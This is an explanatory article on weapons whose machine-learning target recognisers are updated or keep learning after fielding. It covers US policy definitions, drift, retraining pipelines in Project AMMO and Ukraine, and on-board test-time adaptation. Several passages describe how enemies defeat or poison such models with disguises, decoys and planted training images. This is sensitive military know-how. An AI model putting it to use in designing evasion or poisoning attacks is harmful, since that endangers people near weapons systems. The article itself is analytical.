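# Weapons whose machine-learning models change after fielding

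## What can change in a weapon after it is fielded

Some drones, missiles and loitering munitions (small aircraft that circle an area until they find a target, then dive into it) carry machine-learning models, which are software whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it rule by rule. Developers can leave a model unchanged after the weapon enters service, replace it occasionally with a newer version, or build it to keep changing during flight. The choice affects how well the weapon copes with an enemy who adapts, and how far earlier test results still describe the weapon troops are using.

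The United States was the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The policy dates from 2012, and the Department of Defense revised it in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments, and a prototype counts as fielded once it is available for operational use. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, to issue an updated directive within 90 days. The definitions used here are from the 2023 version.

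### Learned models, training and weights

A program that has to decide whether a picture from a drone's camera shows a tank can't rely on hand-written rules about turrets and tracks, because angle, light and mud vary too much. Programmers now usually write one general formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and have a computer search for good values. The formula takes the picture as a grid of numbers $x$ and produces a score $y$, say 0.93 for "tank". In symbols, the model is $y = f(x; w)$, where $w$ stands for all the weights.

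The search for good values is training. It starts from more or less random weights. The computer runs the model on a picture that a person has already labelled, measures the error $L$ between the score and the right answer, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L$$

Here $\nabla L$ lists, for each weight, how steeply the error rises as that weight grows, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over the whole collection of pictures, usually many times. When the error stops falling, the resulting file of weights, together with the formula, is the learned model. "Learning" here means adjusting the weights. If the developers later want a better model, they assemble a new, usually larger set of data that matches current conditions more closely, as CSIS describes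 it, and fit the weights again.

An engineer cannot read a model's weights to find out how the weapon will respond to an image it has not encountered before. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) warns that small disturbances in the input can cause chaotic changes in the output, and that typically no formal theory guarantees the model's behaviour. The paper comes from the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and a Johns Hopkins laboratory. Testers therefore have to run the model on many examples and generalise from the results. When the weights change, they have to reassess how much of that generalisation still holds.

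These models can do several jobs in a weapon. The most discussed is target recognition, in which the model classifies what the sensors pick up as, for example, a tank, a truck, a radar or empty ground. Tracking follows one object from frame to frame as it moves or passes behind a tree. Navigation works out where the weapon is and which way it should go, which matters most when jamming cuts off satellite signals or the radio link. Flight control turns a desired path into movements of the fins, rotors or engine.

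A single weapon may combine several of them. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, each quadcopter could adjust its flight path after losing the radio link and could use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). Flight control is less well documented, but CSIS quotes an official in the Pentagon's hypersonics office who said in 2020 that he wanted future missiles to use AI to "optimize flight characteristics".

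A tracker revises its estimate of a target's position many times a second, and a navigation system does the same for its own position. Neither is learning in the sense used here, because the weights that produce the estimates do not change. If someone restarted either system and fed it the same recording, it would produce the same estimates.

### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Whether a weapon learns is separate from whether it is autonomous. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. That includes weapons that a supervisor can override, so long as they can proceed without the supervisor's input. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy. In its autonomous mode, CSIS explains, it loiters over a region for up to nine hours, waits for radio emissions that match an onboard library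 of enemy radars, homes in on the source and attacks. The Harpy is decades old, and Allen cites it to show that a weapon can be highly autonomous without machine learning.

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target at the end, as long as the operator decides what to engage. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 loitering munition fit this description. Just Security reports that operators largely piloted them by hand and gave up control only at the final dive, when the terminal guidance could pursue the selected target even if the data link failed.

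For weapons with a learned target recogniser, much hangs on "specific target group". Just Security infers from the directive's examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, that a category as broad as "any armored vehicle" might be too loose. The directive is in fact more explicit than that. Its glossary excludes general classes of targets and even a specific type, such as one model of tank. So an operator who launches a drone with the instruction to attack whatever its model classifies as a tank has not selected a specific target group, and a drone that works this way is autonomous under the definition. (How long a formation stays the same group once its tanks scatter is less clear, and there Just Security has a point.)

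The definition depends entirely on selecting and engaging targets, so a learned model that only steers a weapon does not make it autonomous. The hardware does not determine whether a weapon is autonomous either. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out the whole mission cycle by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. Just Security interprets this as a potentially autonomous weapon operating as a semi-autonomous one.

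### Five arrangements

The Pentagon expects the software in these weapons to change. Under Directive 3000.09, testers of any AI system must confirm that its autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The directive does not specify how often this should happen or who should do it. Five arrangements cover most of the possibilities, though the boundaries between them are not sharp, especially between the third and the fourth.

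| Arrangement | What changes | Who changes it | How fast | Can anyone test the changed weapon before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing in the model | Nobody | No change between major upgrades | There is no changed model to test; the version in service is the one that passed |
| Frozen model with updated data files | Lists and reference data the software consults, such as a target library or a map; the weights stay the same | Intelligence and mission-planning staff | As new information arrives, usually between missions | Yes. Staff can inspect the new entries and run the software with them |
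| Periodic retraining | The weights, as a numbered new version | The developer or a military software office | Every few months or years | Yes. There is time for a full round of tests on each version |
| Frequent retraining | The weights, in a stream of versions | The developer, or a team close to the units | Every few days or weeks | In part. The interval between versions limits the tests, so most of them must be automatic |
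| On-board learning | The weights or control parameters, inside the weapon | The learning procedure itself, within limits that engineers set beforehand | Seconds to hours, during use | Not in its changed form. Testers can examine the starting model, the learning procedure and the limits |

In the second arrangement, a change to a data file can alter what a weapon does quite drastically, even though the software stays the same. If one radar is added to a library like the Harpy's, the weapon will attack a transmitter that it would have passed over the day before. Unlike with retraining, a person can open the file, see the new entry and say roughly what it will do. Retraining may change every number in a model's weights, and a reviewer who compares the old and new files can learn almost nothing about which pictures the weapon will now classify differently.

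Periodic and frequent retraining use the same technique, but more frequent retraining leaves less time for testing between the end of training and the first mission. Testers can take a version released twice a year to a test range, but they can probably check a weekly version only in a simulator and against a fixed set of recorded examples.

If a weapon learns on board, the weights that guide its attack may not exist until it is on its way to the target, which would prevent engineers from testing them before launch. They can, however, copy and test a reusable drone's altered weights between flights. A loitering munition destroys itself, so engineers can recover the changes to its weights only if it transmitted them first.

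The subject of the third column has become political as well as technical. Many military models come from private suppliers, and a supplier that can push a new version to a fielded system can change how that system behaves. The White House memorandum directs national security agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement covers who may make a change, but it leaves open how to judge the changed system. A substantial enough modification to an approved autonomous weapon can require a new approval by senior officials.

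Public descriptions of weapons often leave out which arrangement applies. Just Security, for example, relays Ukrainian intelligence claims about the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. The account describes what the software does in flight but not how often, if ever, the manufacturer replaces it.

### Two senses of drift

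People who work with learned models often say that a model has "drifted", and they may mean either of two things.

Distribution shift occurs when a model receives inputs unlike those of its training data, for example because the enemy hangs netting over his tanks, the season turns, or a camera lens gets scratched. The model's accuracy drops, although its response to any given picture stays the same. Behavioural drift occurs when the same picture produces a different score from the one it produced last month, because someone retrained the model or the model learned on board. The term covers deliberate updates that take a minute to install as well as slow, accidental changes. It also covers a new library entry, if the question is what the whole weapon does with a given signal.

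Changes in a model's weights and changes in its accuracy need not coincide, as an invented example shows. Suppose a frozen recogniser correctly identifies 95 percent of bare tanks and 60 percent of tanks under netting. In testing, one tank in ten is under netting, so overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 percent. A year later the enemy puts half its tanks under netting, and accuracy falls to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5 percent, although the weights have not changed. The developers then retrain the model on pictures of netted tanks, and the new version identifies 93 percent of bare tanks and 90 percent of netted ones. With half the tanks under netting, its accuracy is 0.5 × 93 + 0.5 × 90 = 91.5 percent, the same as in the original test.

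The new version behaves differently from the old one, even though its overall accuracy has returned to the earlier level. It gives a different answer for at least 30 in every 100 netted tanks, as intended, but it also misses at least 2 in every 100 bare tanks that the old version got right.

Both kinds of drift also make old test results less useful, but for different reasons. After a distribution shift, the results are still true of the software, but the conditions it was tested under no longer hold. After behavioural drift, the software itself has changed since the tests. Engineers can, at least in principle, tell the two apart by saving inputs and rerunning the model on them later. If the outputs match the old ones but performance in the field has fallen, the cause is outside the model.

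Kapusta and colleagues make much the same distinction when they list input data drift and sensor degradation among the things that can happen to an AI system, and then call learning over time "functionally, internal drift". Elsewhere they blur it by writing that models may drift from their original behaviour as the environment or the input data shift. This is true of a model that is still learning, because new inputs change its weights, but not of a frozen model, which may make more errors but still responds to the same input as it did before.

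A frozen model can become outdated without any obvious sign, so somebody has to keep checking it. That may not always happen. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including systems that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so for a few of them monitoring may not have been decided yet.

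### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

A change to one component of a weapon can have effects well beyond that component. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "interactive complexity" for systems whose parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see. At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, but a control-room light that reported the command sent to the valve, rather than the valve's position, suggested that it had closed. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water. A learned model in a weapon can also affect many other parts. Its score for "tank" may decide whether the tracker locks on, the tracker's estimate steers the aircraft, and the steering determines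 what the camera sees next. Suppose the tracker locks on at any score above 0.8, and a retrained model gives 0.85 to objects that used to get 0.7. The tracker will now lock on to those objects, although nobody has changed the tracker itself. An operator used to the previous version has no obvious way to notice this, and there are more such interactions to miss when several weapons with different versions work together.

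Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next with little time or slack to intervene. Perrow distinguished it from complexity. In his account, a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so most mistakes there don't need immediate correction. He thought the accidents hardest to prevent arise in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A munition in its final dive is about as tightly coupled as a machine can be. Changing the model in service affects the slack at an earlier point, between the change and its first consequences. If a new version has a fault, two months of testing may reveal it in time to withdraw the version, but a version loaded the same morning would carry the fault into combat. With on-board learning, the change and the attack can happen in the same flight. A force that can replace a model within days can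 also remove a known fault within days. Before it fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, the Department of Defense requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

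## Retraining between missions: from battlefield data to a new model

In May 2025, lawyers and technical experts at the Future of Warfare and the Law Symposium discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks. The other side's autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks as military objectives, and a software update follows. The scenario comes from the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army lawyers, who think forces should make such updates "sometimes in hours, not weeks or months". The lawyers were mainly interested in when an update needs a new legal review, but there is also the practical question of what engineers would have to do in those hours.

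In 2023 images appeared of Russian bombers covered in tyres, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Observers guessed that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that match their sensor images against a stored image. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to identify it as a plane. Neither account shows that the tyres protected a bomber from attack.

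### Why a fixed model gets worse

Let $x$ be a picture and $y$ its correct label. On day $t$ the weapon meets picture-label pairs with probabilities $P_t(x, y)$, a joint distribution that covers both how common tanks are and what they look like. Let $\ell$ be 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The expected error of a model with weights $w$ on that day is

$$R_t(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\big[\ell(f(x; w),\, y)\big]$$

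Engineers choose weights $w_0$ that make $R_0(w_0)$ small, and testers estimate that number before fielding. If the force then freezes the model, $w_0$ stays where it is while $P_t$ moves, and the error that matters in the field is $R_t(w_0)$. The two errors are tied together only as closely as the two distributions are:

$$|R_t(w_0) - R_0(w_0)| \le d(P_0, P_t)$$

Here $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of picture-label pairs. If $d$ is 0.02, a model with an 8 percent error in testing has an error of at most 10 percent now. If $d$ is 0.5, the error could be anything up to 58 percent, and the old test is nearly worthless as a guarantee. The inequality gives a limit and not a forecast. Grass turning brown in August changes a great many pictures, but the error may hardly move if the model never relied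 on the colour of grass. (Nobody can measure $d$ directly for battlefield images, so the inequality is useful mainly for seeing what a test result depends on.)

Retraining means fitting new weights $w_t$ to examples drawn from something close to $P_t$. How engineers should do that depends on how the distribution has changed. The joint distribution is the product of $P_t(y)$, how often each kind of object appears, and $P_t(x \mid y)$, what that kind of object looks like. An offensive puts more tanks on the road and changes the first factor. Covering tanks with tyres changes the second. It may also change the correct label for a given picture, because a low heap of tyres beside a track used to be rubbish and might now be a tank. When an appearance is merely new, the old labels are still correct and engineers only have to add examples. But if the correct label for the same picture has changed,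 engineers need to find and remove the old examples that would train the new model to give the wrong answer.

### New terrain and deliberate disguise

Alex Campbell, the Navy lead at the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology), gave the supplier Latent AI two reasons to retrain the models on underwater vehicles. The seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii, and the adversary's tactics and capabilities keep changing. Both change $P_t$, but they call for different responses.

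Seabeds and snow do not change in response to the model. Engineers can survey a seabed before the vehicles arrive, or film snow one winter and use the footage the next. A version that worked off Hawaii should work there again if engineers kept it. They can therefore include much of this variation in the training data in advance. The datasets in Brave1 Dataroom, a secure platform where Ukrainian firms train military models, already cover different weather, times of day and sensor systems, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

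An enemy who changes his appearance on purpose looks for the change that does the most damage. Formally, he picks

$$\max_{P \in A} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x; w_0),\, y)\big]$$

where $A$ is the set of distributions he can bring about with the paint, netting and tyres he has. A low average error over a year of ordinary weather tells testers very little about this maximum. Nor does the enemy need to see the weights to search for it, since he can watch which trucks come back. He may even be able to rehearse. Most of the algorithms that guide Ukrainian drones on their final approach derive from free open-source models, as Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Breaking Defense (2025), and anyone can download those and try disguises on them in a workshop. A disguise that fools the public model won't necessarily fool a version retrained on secret data, but it is a cheap place to start.

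Since late May 2026, Russian bloggers have posted photographs of army trucks painted in black and white zebra stripes and other jagged patterns. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin, quoted in the UT Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), said the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images used to train the Ukrainian drones' classifier. He expected any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because the Ukrainians would retrain on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the paint.

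It is less clear whether the paint works. One of the Russian bloggers who wrote about it doubted that it would affect modern algorithms. Branka Marijan, of the Canadian research group Project Ploughshares, told Modern Ghana that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, and stripes do not hide a hot engine. If the drones can still recognise the trucks in thermal images, a hurried update to the visual model could be unnecessary, and would carry its own risks.

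### From the camera to the new version

Turning field data into a new model involves much the same stages everywhere. Project AMMO, for example, is a US Navy effort to keep target-recognition models on underwater vehicles up to date. The Defense Innovation Unit's catalogue entry for the project, *Latent AI*, lists monitoring after deployment, getting data off the vehicle, retraining, compiling the model for its hardware, validating it and redeploying it. The entry omits labelling, which may be the slowest stage.

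Recording the data is hard. A small drone's camera can produce more than its memory will hold, so designers may have it save only the frames in which the model reported a target. After a new disguise appears, this discards the frames engineers need, which show the tanks the model missed. A loitering munition leaves engineers only what it transmitted before impact. Jamming may stop it from transmitting anything, so the data can lack the flights that met the most jamming. Reconnaissance drones can fill some of the gap, but they film through different cameras from different heights. Breaking Defense reports that Ukrainian developers often use datasets tailored to one type of drone and one sector of the front. The pictures are then closer to what the drone will see, but fewer suitable ones are available.

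Someone then has to get the recordings to the engineers. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so an underwater vehicle usually has to surface or come home first. On land the obstacles are jamming, narrow bandwidth and secrecy. In its 2026 data strategy, the US Navy treats secrecy as a separate stage and wants to automate security markings and access controls, as GovCIO Media's *Navy CTO* describes. Ukraine's defence ministry anonymises battlefield data and deliberately holds it back for a time to avoid endangering troops who are still fighting, according to Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. Data can also deteriorate on the way. If a unit compresses video heavily to send it over a weak link, it may blur out the gun barrel that distinguishes a tank from a lorry at two kilometres.

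People then label the pictures, typically by drawing a box round each object and naming it. There is far more raw footage than they can handle. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). One frame per second would come to 1.8 billion pictures, while Avengers AI Labs, a training platform run by Ukraine's defence ministry, holds a little over 5 million annotated frames. Engineers therefore have to choose what to label, and software can help them. A tool described in the Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai* entry groups similar data so that new kinds of target stand out sooner. For example, a cluster of a hundred unfamiliar shapes may be the first sign that somebody has started using tyres.

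Labelling is also where enemy deception can most easily get into the data. A tank covered with tyres may look like scrap to a tired labeller as well as to the model, and if he marks it "not a tank", the next version will learn to ignore it. Decoys can cause the opposite error. Suppose engineers collect 2,000 new pictures labelled "tank", and 300 of them show inflatable copies. That is only 15 percent, but the copies all look alike, so the new model will probably become very good at finding them and the force will fire munitions at decoys. The enemy can also lay tyres on farm trailers, so that tyres stop being a useful clue. He can even supply pictures himself, because Ukrainian companies draw some of their training data from social media, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, and Russian soldiers can post there too.

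How often any of this happens in practice is not publicly known. The usual defence is to check each label against something the enemy would have had to fake separately, such as a thermal image of the engine or footage of what was left after a strike. This takes more time. Letting the current model label the new pictures and having people correct its labels is faster, but any mistake they overlook goes back into training.

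Fitting the new weights is often the quickest step. Engineers usually start from the current version of the model or an open-source one, rather than from random numbers, and run the usual training procedure on a mixture of old and new pictures. CSIS found after dozens of interviews that the Ukrainian industry favours small models trained on small datasets, because these run on cheap onboard chips and developers can retrain them quickly. The main danger is getting the mixture wrong. If it contains too few striped trucks, the model still misses them, but if it contains too many, Marijan told Modern Ghana, the system may start flagging civilian vehicles and buildings whose logos or printed designs resemble the stripes. A crude disguise can therefore provoke an overreaction that makes the weapon more dangerous to bystanders, even if the enemy didn't plan it.

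Testers then check the new version on labelled pictures that the engineers kept out of training, partly to find cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. If the test pictures come from the same batch as the training pictures, both sets will have the same faults. For example, a model that has learned to classify rubber decoys as tanks will score well if the decoys in the test pictures are also labelled as tanks.

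The version that passes is usually too big for the weapon. Engineers compile it for the weapon's chip and often quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the file to a quarter of its size. The rounding also shifts individual scores slightly, which can push a tank from just above the tracker's lock-on threshold to just below it. The Defense Innovation Unit describes the accuracy lost in this kind of compression as minimal, which may well be right on average, but because individual scores can change, testers also need to check the compiled file for every type of chip in the force.

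The last step is installation. The supplier or a military software office signs the file so that the weapon can reject an altered one, and then units have to load it. That could mean plugging in several thousand drones stored in crates near the front. Installation used to be even slower on the Navy's underwater vehicles. According to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026), updates to target-recognition software followed the hardware maintenance schedule and had to wait for the vehicle to return to the surface. Domino, a San Francisco software company, is the main supplier on Project AMMO.

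### What a slow update costs

An invented example shows how much the length of the loop matters. Say 100 tanks pass a force's drones every day and the model recognises 90 percent of them. Then the tyres appear and recognition falls to 60 percent. The drones now miss 40 tanks a day instead of 10, which is 30 extra. If a new version takes $T$ days to arrive and restores the old rate completely, the number of extra misses is

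$$100 \times (0.90 - 0.60) \times T = 30\,T$$

An update that takes 3 days leads to 90 extra missed tanks, and one that takes 30 days leads to 900. An update that takes six months, as the Navy's used to for its underwater vehicles, would lead to about 5,500.

The calculation counts from the day the tyres appear, but engineers can start work only once someone notices the problem. A missed tank leaves no entry in the weapon's log, so someone has to discover it another way, perhaps by reviewing footage by hand or using another drone with a different sensor. If that takes 10 days, a 3-day update arrives 13 days after the tyres appear, by which time 390 tanks have been missed. Cutting the update from three days to one would prevent 60 of those misses, and noticing the problem a week earlier would prevent 210. That is a reason to spend money on monitoring as well as on faster retraining. One AMMO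 tool, described in the Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs* entry, monitors incoming data for drift. This kind of alarm doesn't need correct labels, so it can go off early, but it can show only that the pictures have changed, not that the model's answers have got worse.

Some of the delay is hard to eliminate. Humphreys spoke of thousands of images. If 100 tyre-covered tanks pass in a day and each yields 20 usable frames, the force has 2,000 images, but they show only 100 tanks, and 20 frames of the same tank improve a model much less than frames of 20 different tanks would. Engineers who want more variety have to wait for more tanks to appear or fake the images, for instance by pasting tyres onto old photographs. Faked images are quick to make and need no hand labelling, but their value depends on how well the engineers guess how the enemy will arrange the tyres.

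Another drone may still find a missed tank, or an operator may spot it on the screen. But the new version may restore only part of the lost performance. If it reaches 80 percent instead of 90, the force keeps missing 10 extra tanks a day after the update, and over a month those misses outnumber the ones caused by the 3-day delay.

### Project AMMO's update times

The most detailed public figures on retraining speed come from Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations (AMMO), a target-recognition project whose vehicles look for mines with sonar and cameras. AMMO is not a weapon, but much of its retraining loop is the same as a weapon's.

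The Defense Innovation Unit signed prototype agreements with five software companies in 2022, and by April 2024 each had deployed its part of the pipeline, according to Verdict (2024). The main trial came at a Navy exercise in the autumn of 2023. Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme manager, said that during the exercise the team collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned updated models to the operators. The tools reduced the time needed for an update by 97 percent, the trade site ExecutiveBiz reported. The published figures do not quite agree with each other:

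| Published | Source of the figure | What it measures | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Defense Innovation Unit, relayed by Verdict | Updating a model | 6 months | "a few days" | 97% at the exercise |
| June 2024 | Domino Data Lab (2024), supplier's claim | Putting a model on the vehicle | 6 months | 2 weeks | about 92% |
| June 2024 | Same supplier's claim | Retraining a model | 12 months | 2 weeks | about 96% |
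| August 2026 | Domino Data Lab, supplier's claim | Putting a model on the vehicle | 6 months | 6 days | about 97% |
| August 2026 | Same supplier's claim | Retraining a model | 12 months | 6 days | about 98% |

On the same day in June 2024, the Pentagon office spoke of a few days and its supplier spoke of two weeks. They may have been measuring different parts of the process. A 97 percent cut from six months leaves five or six days, almost exactly the figure Domino gave in 2026. So the newer claim may reflect faster work since 2024, or it may restate what the team did at the 2023 exercise. It is also unclear whether these times cover the whole loop, including labelling and a full round of tests.

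The Navy has kept paying for the work, which is some evidence that it finds the pipeline useful. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that a $16.5 million award in April 2025 widened the project beyond mines. A contract worth up to $99.7 million followed in April 2026, when the United States was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Stone (2026), in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the strait in a week instead of a year. He was describing a hypothetical move, and a Navy spokesman had no immediate comment. Such a move would combine both kinds of shift, because the vehicles would meet a different seabed and different mines.

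These figures all measure speed. A Navy commander said AMMO had improved the service's ability to detect targets, but he did not say by how much. Without knowing how many more mines the vehicles find because of a six-day cycle, one can't judge how useful the extra speed is.

### Ukraine's combat footage

Ukraine has the most wartime experience of retraining models for weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that automatic target recognition is already routine there, although no country has fielded a drone that reliably handles the whole mission by itself. Ukraine gets its retraining data largely from DELTA, the battle-management system that collects video and reports from across the front.

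During 2026 the Ukrainian government has been giving developers access to this data. Hubina (2026), in *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*, reported the launch of Brave1 Dataroom on 20 January. It runs on software from the American company Palantir, and its first datasets were visual and thermal images of aerial targets such as the Shahed attack drone. By June more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access. On 12 March the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, offered allies a platform with constantly updated datasets. According to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, these include millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. In September Britain became the first foreign government to join Avengers AI Labs. British firms will train their models inside a secure perimeter and can't download the dataset.

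These arrangements deal mainly with the early steps of the loop. A company with access to Avengers gets frames that have already been collected and labelled, so it can go almost directly to training. It can't control how recent the frames are. Resilience Media describes the data as continuously updated and near real time, while Livingstone reports that the defence ministry releases it on a delay. Both can be true if the delay is short. If the delay is three weeks, a company that depends on the platform can't respond to a new disguise for at least that long, however fast it trains.

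Companies whose drones fly at the front can also gather footage from their own operations, which CSIS lists as one way Ukrainian developers build their datasets. This footage is probably more recent but covers a narrower range of targets, which is a reasonable trade-off for a drone that will only fly over one stretch of the front.

Much less public information is available about how long the rest of the loop takes, and figures comparable to AMMO's six days are hard to find for named Ukrainian drone makers. CSIS says that developers can update their small models quickly, and that recognition software needs continuous real-world data to stay accurate as the enemy refines its evasion. The Lieber Institute's "hours" is a view of what forces need and isn't based on measurement. Some Ukrainian teams may well produce a new version within days, given how small their models are and how closely they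 work with the units. A manufacturer would have good reason to keep its update time secret, since the Russians could use it to estimate how long a new disguise will last.

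## Models that keep learning while the weapon is in use

Drones already in the air fly with the old model, however quickly a force retrains it. On-board learning would remove that delay, but no one could test the new weights before use, and the software would have to determine without help whether its last answer was right.

### The learning loop

On-board learning repeats the weight adjustment of ordinary training on each picture as it arrives:

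$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L\big(f(x_t; w_t),\, \hat{y}_t\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture that arrives at step $t$, and $\hat{y}_t$ is the answer the loop uses as correct. In ordinary training that answer is a label supplied by a person, but there is no label in flight, so the error signal has to come from another source.

A gun that learns to aim ahead of a moving vehicle can measure how far each shot missed, but a target recogniser has no comparable measure of its errors. If it passes over a tank under netting, probably nothing later in the flight will reveal the mistake, and a loitering munition that dives on a farm trailer destroys itself along with the evidence. An operator could correct the model by radio, but not when the link is jammed, and jamming is a major reason for giving a drone its own recogniser. A second sensor can help, as long as the enemy hasn't fooled both. Without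 these corrections, the model has only its own output to learn from. Methods for learning without labels often set $\hat{y}_t$ to a pseudo-label, which is the answer that the model, or a slightly different copy of it, has just given.

An invented example shows how a wrong pseudo-label can reinforce itself. A drone films a farm trailer covered with tyres, and the model scores it 0.6 for "tank", so the loop takes "tank" as the correct answer. In the simplest kind of classifier the score is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and one learning step on this picture changes $z$ to

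$$z + s\,(1-p)$$

where $s$ depends on the step size and the picture. With $s = 0.5$, the next, nearly identical frame scores 0.65, the one after that 0.69, and after seven steps the score is 0.81. A tracker that locks on above 0.8 would now lock on to the trailer. At 25 frames a second this takes less than a third of a second, and no new information about the trailer has entered the calculation. Had the first score been 0.4, the same rule would have pushed it towards zero, even if the object had been a real tank.

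### Adapting to unlabelled pictures

Adjusting a model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive is known as test-time adaptation, and it often works despite this problem. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, split each learning step into two parts:

$$w_n = w_{n-1} + d_n + \epsilon_n$$

The term $d_n$ is the step that true labels would have produced, and $\epsilon_n$ is the error that wrong pseudo-labels add. If the model still gets most pictures right, $d_n$ outweighs $\epsilon_n$ and the model improves. Fog or a noisy sensor degrades every picture in much the same way, so the pictures the model still recognises can help it adjust for the rest.

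Deliberate disguise is a less favourable case because the model tends to get all the disguised tanks wrong in the same way, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out. An enemy who knows that a drone learns in flight could also show it misleading objects. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, argue that a more adaptable classifier is more open to manipulation, but they were discussing software that detects cyberattacks and did not test the claim on a weapon.

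A common way to limit the damage is to keep two copies of the model. One copy, the "student", learns at every step. The other, the "teacher", supplies the pseudo-labels and follows the student slowly. With $v_n$ for the teacher's weights and $w_n$ for the student's,

$$v_n = \beta v_{n-1} + (1-\beta) w_n$$

and $\beta$ is usually 0.999. Averaging smooths out individual mistakes, but it also gradually replaces the original model. After $n$ steps the original weights make up a share $\beta^n$ of the teacher, which is 37 percent after 1,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 5,000. From then on the pseudo-labels come almost entirely from what the student has learned, mistakes included.

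Sójka and colleagues tested how long the benefit of adaptation lasts. They took an image classifier trained on clean photographs and ran it on ImageNet-C, a standard collection of photographs degraded by effects such as noise, blur and weather. Without adaptation, it classified 18.0 percent of them correctly. With a simple teacher-student method, it reached 27.3 percent over one pass through the collection. When they repeated the same sequence 20 times without resetting the model, average accuracy fell to 7.9 percent, less than half the accuracy without adaptation. When they froze the teacher at its original weights, so that only the student learned, accuracy over the 20 repeats was 31.3 percent.

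The same pattern appeared in several published methods, though not in all tests. In 21 of 40 long runs across four methods, accuracy ended at least one percentage point below that of the unadapted model. Freezing the teacher cut this to three runs. But it also lowered the score of CoTTA, a method that was doing well, from 52.8 percent to 35.4 percent on the repeated ImageNet-C sequence.

That good result depended on learning from 64 pictures at a time. With 10 at a time, the original CoTTA scored 3.8 percent on the same sequence. A drone that has to adapt within seconds would probably have to learn from small batches. Even a large batch might show only a few objects, because consecutive frames from one camera are nearly identical. In a separate test on small pictures, Sójka and colleagues sorted the stream so that pictures of the same class tended to arrive together, which lowered accuracy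 even with a frozen teacher.

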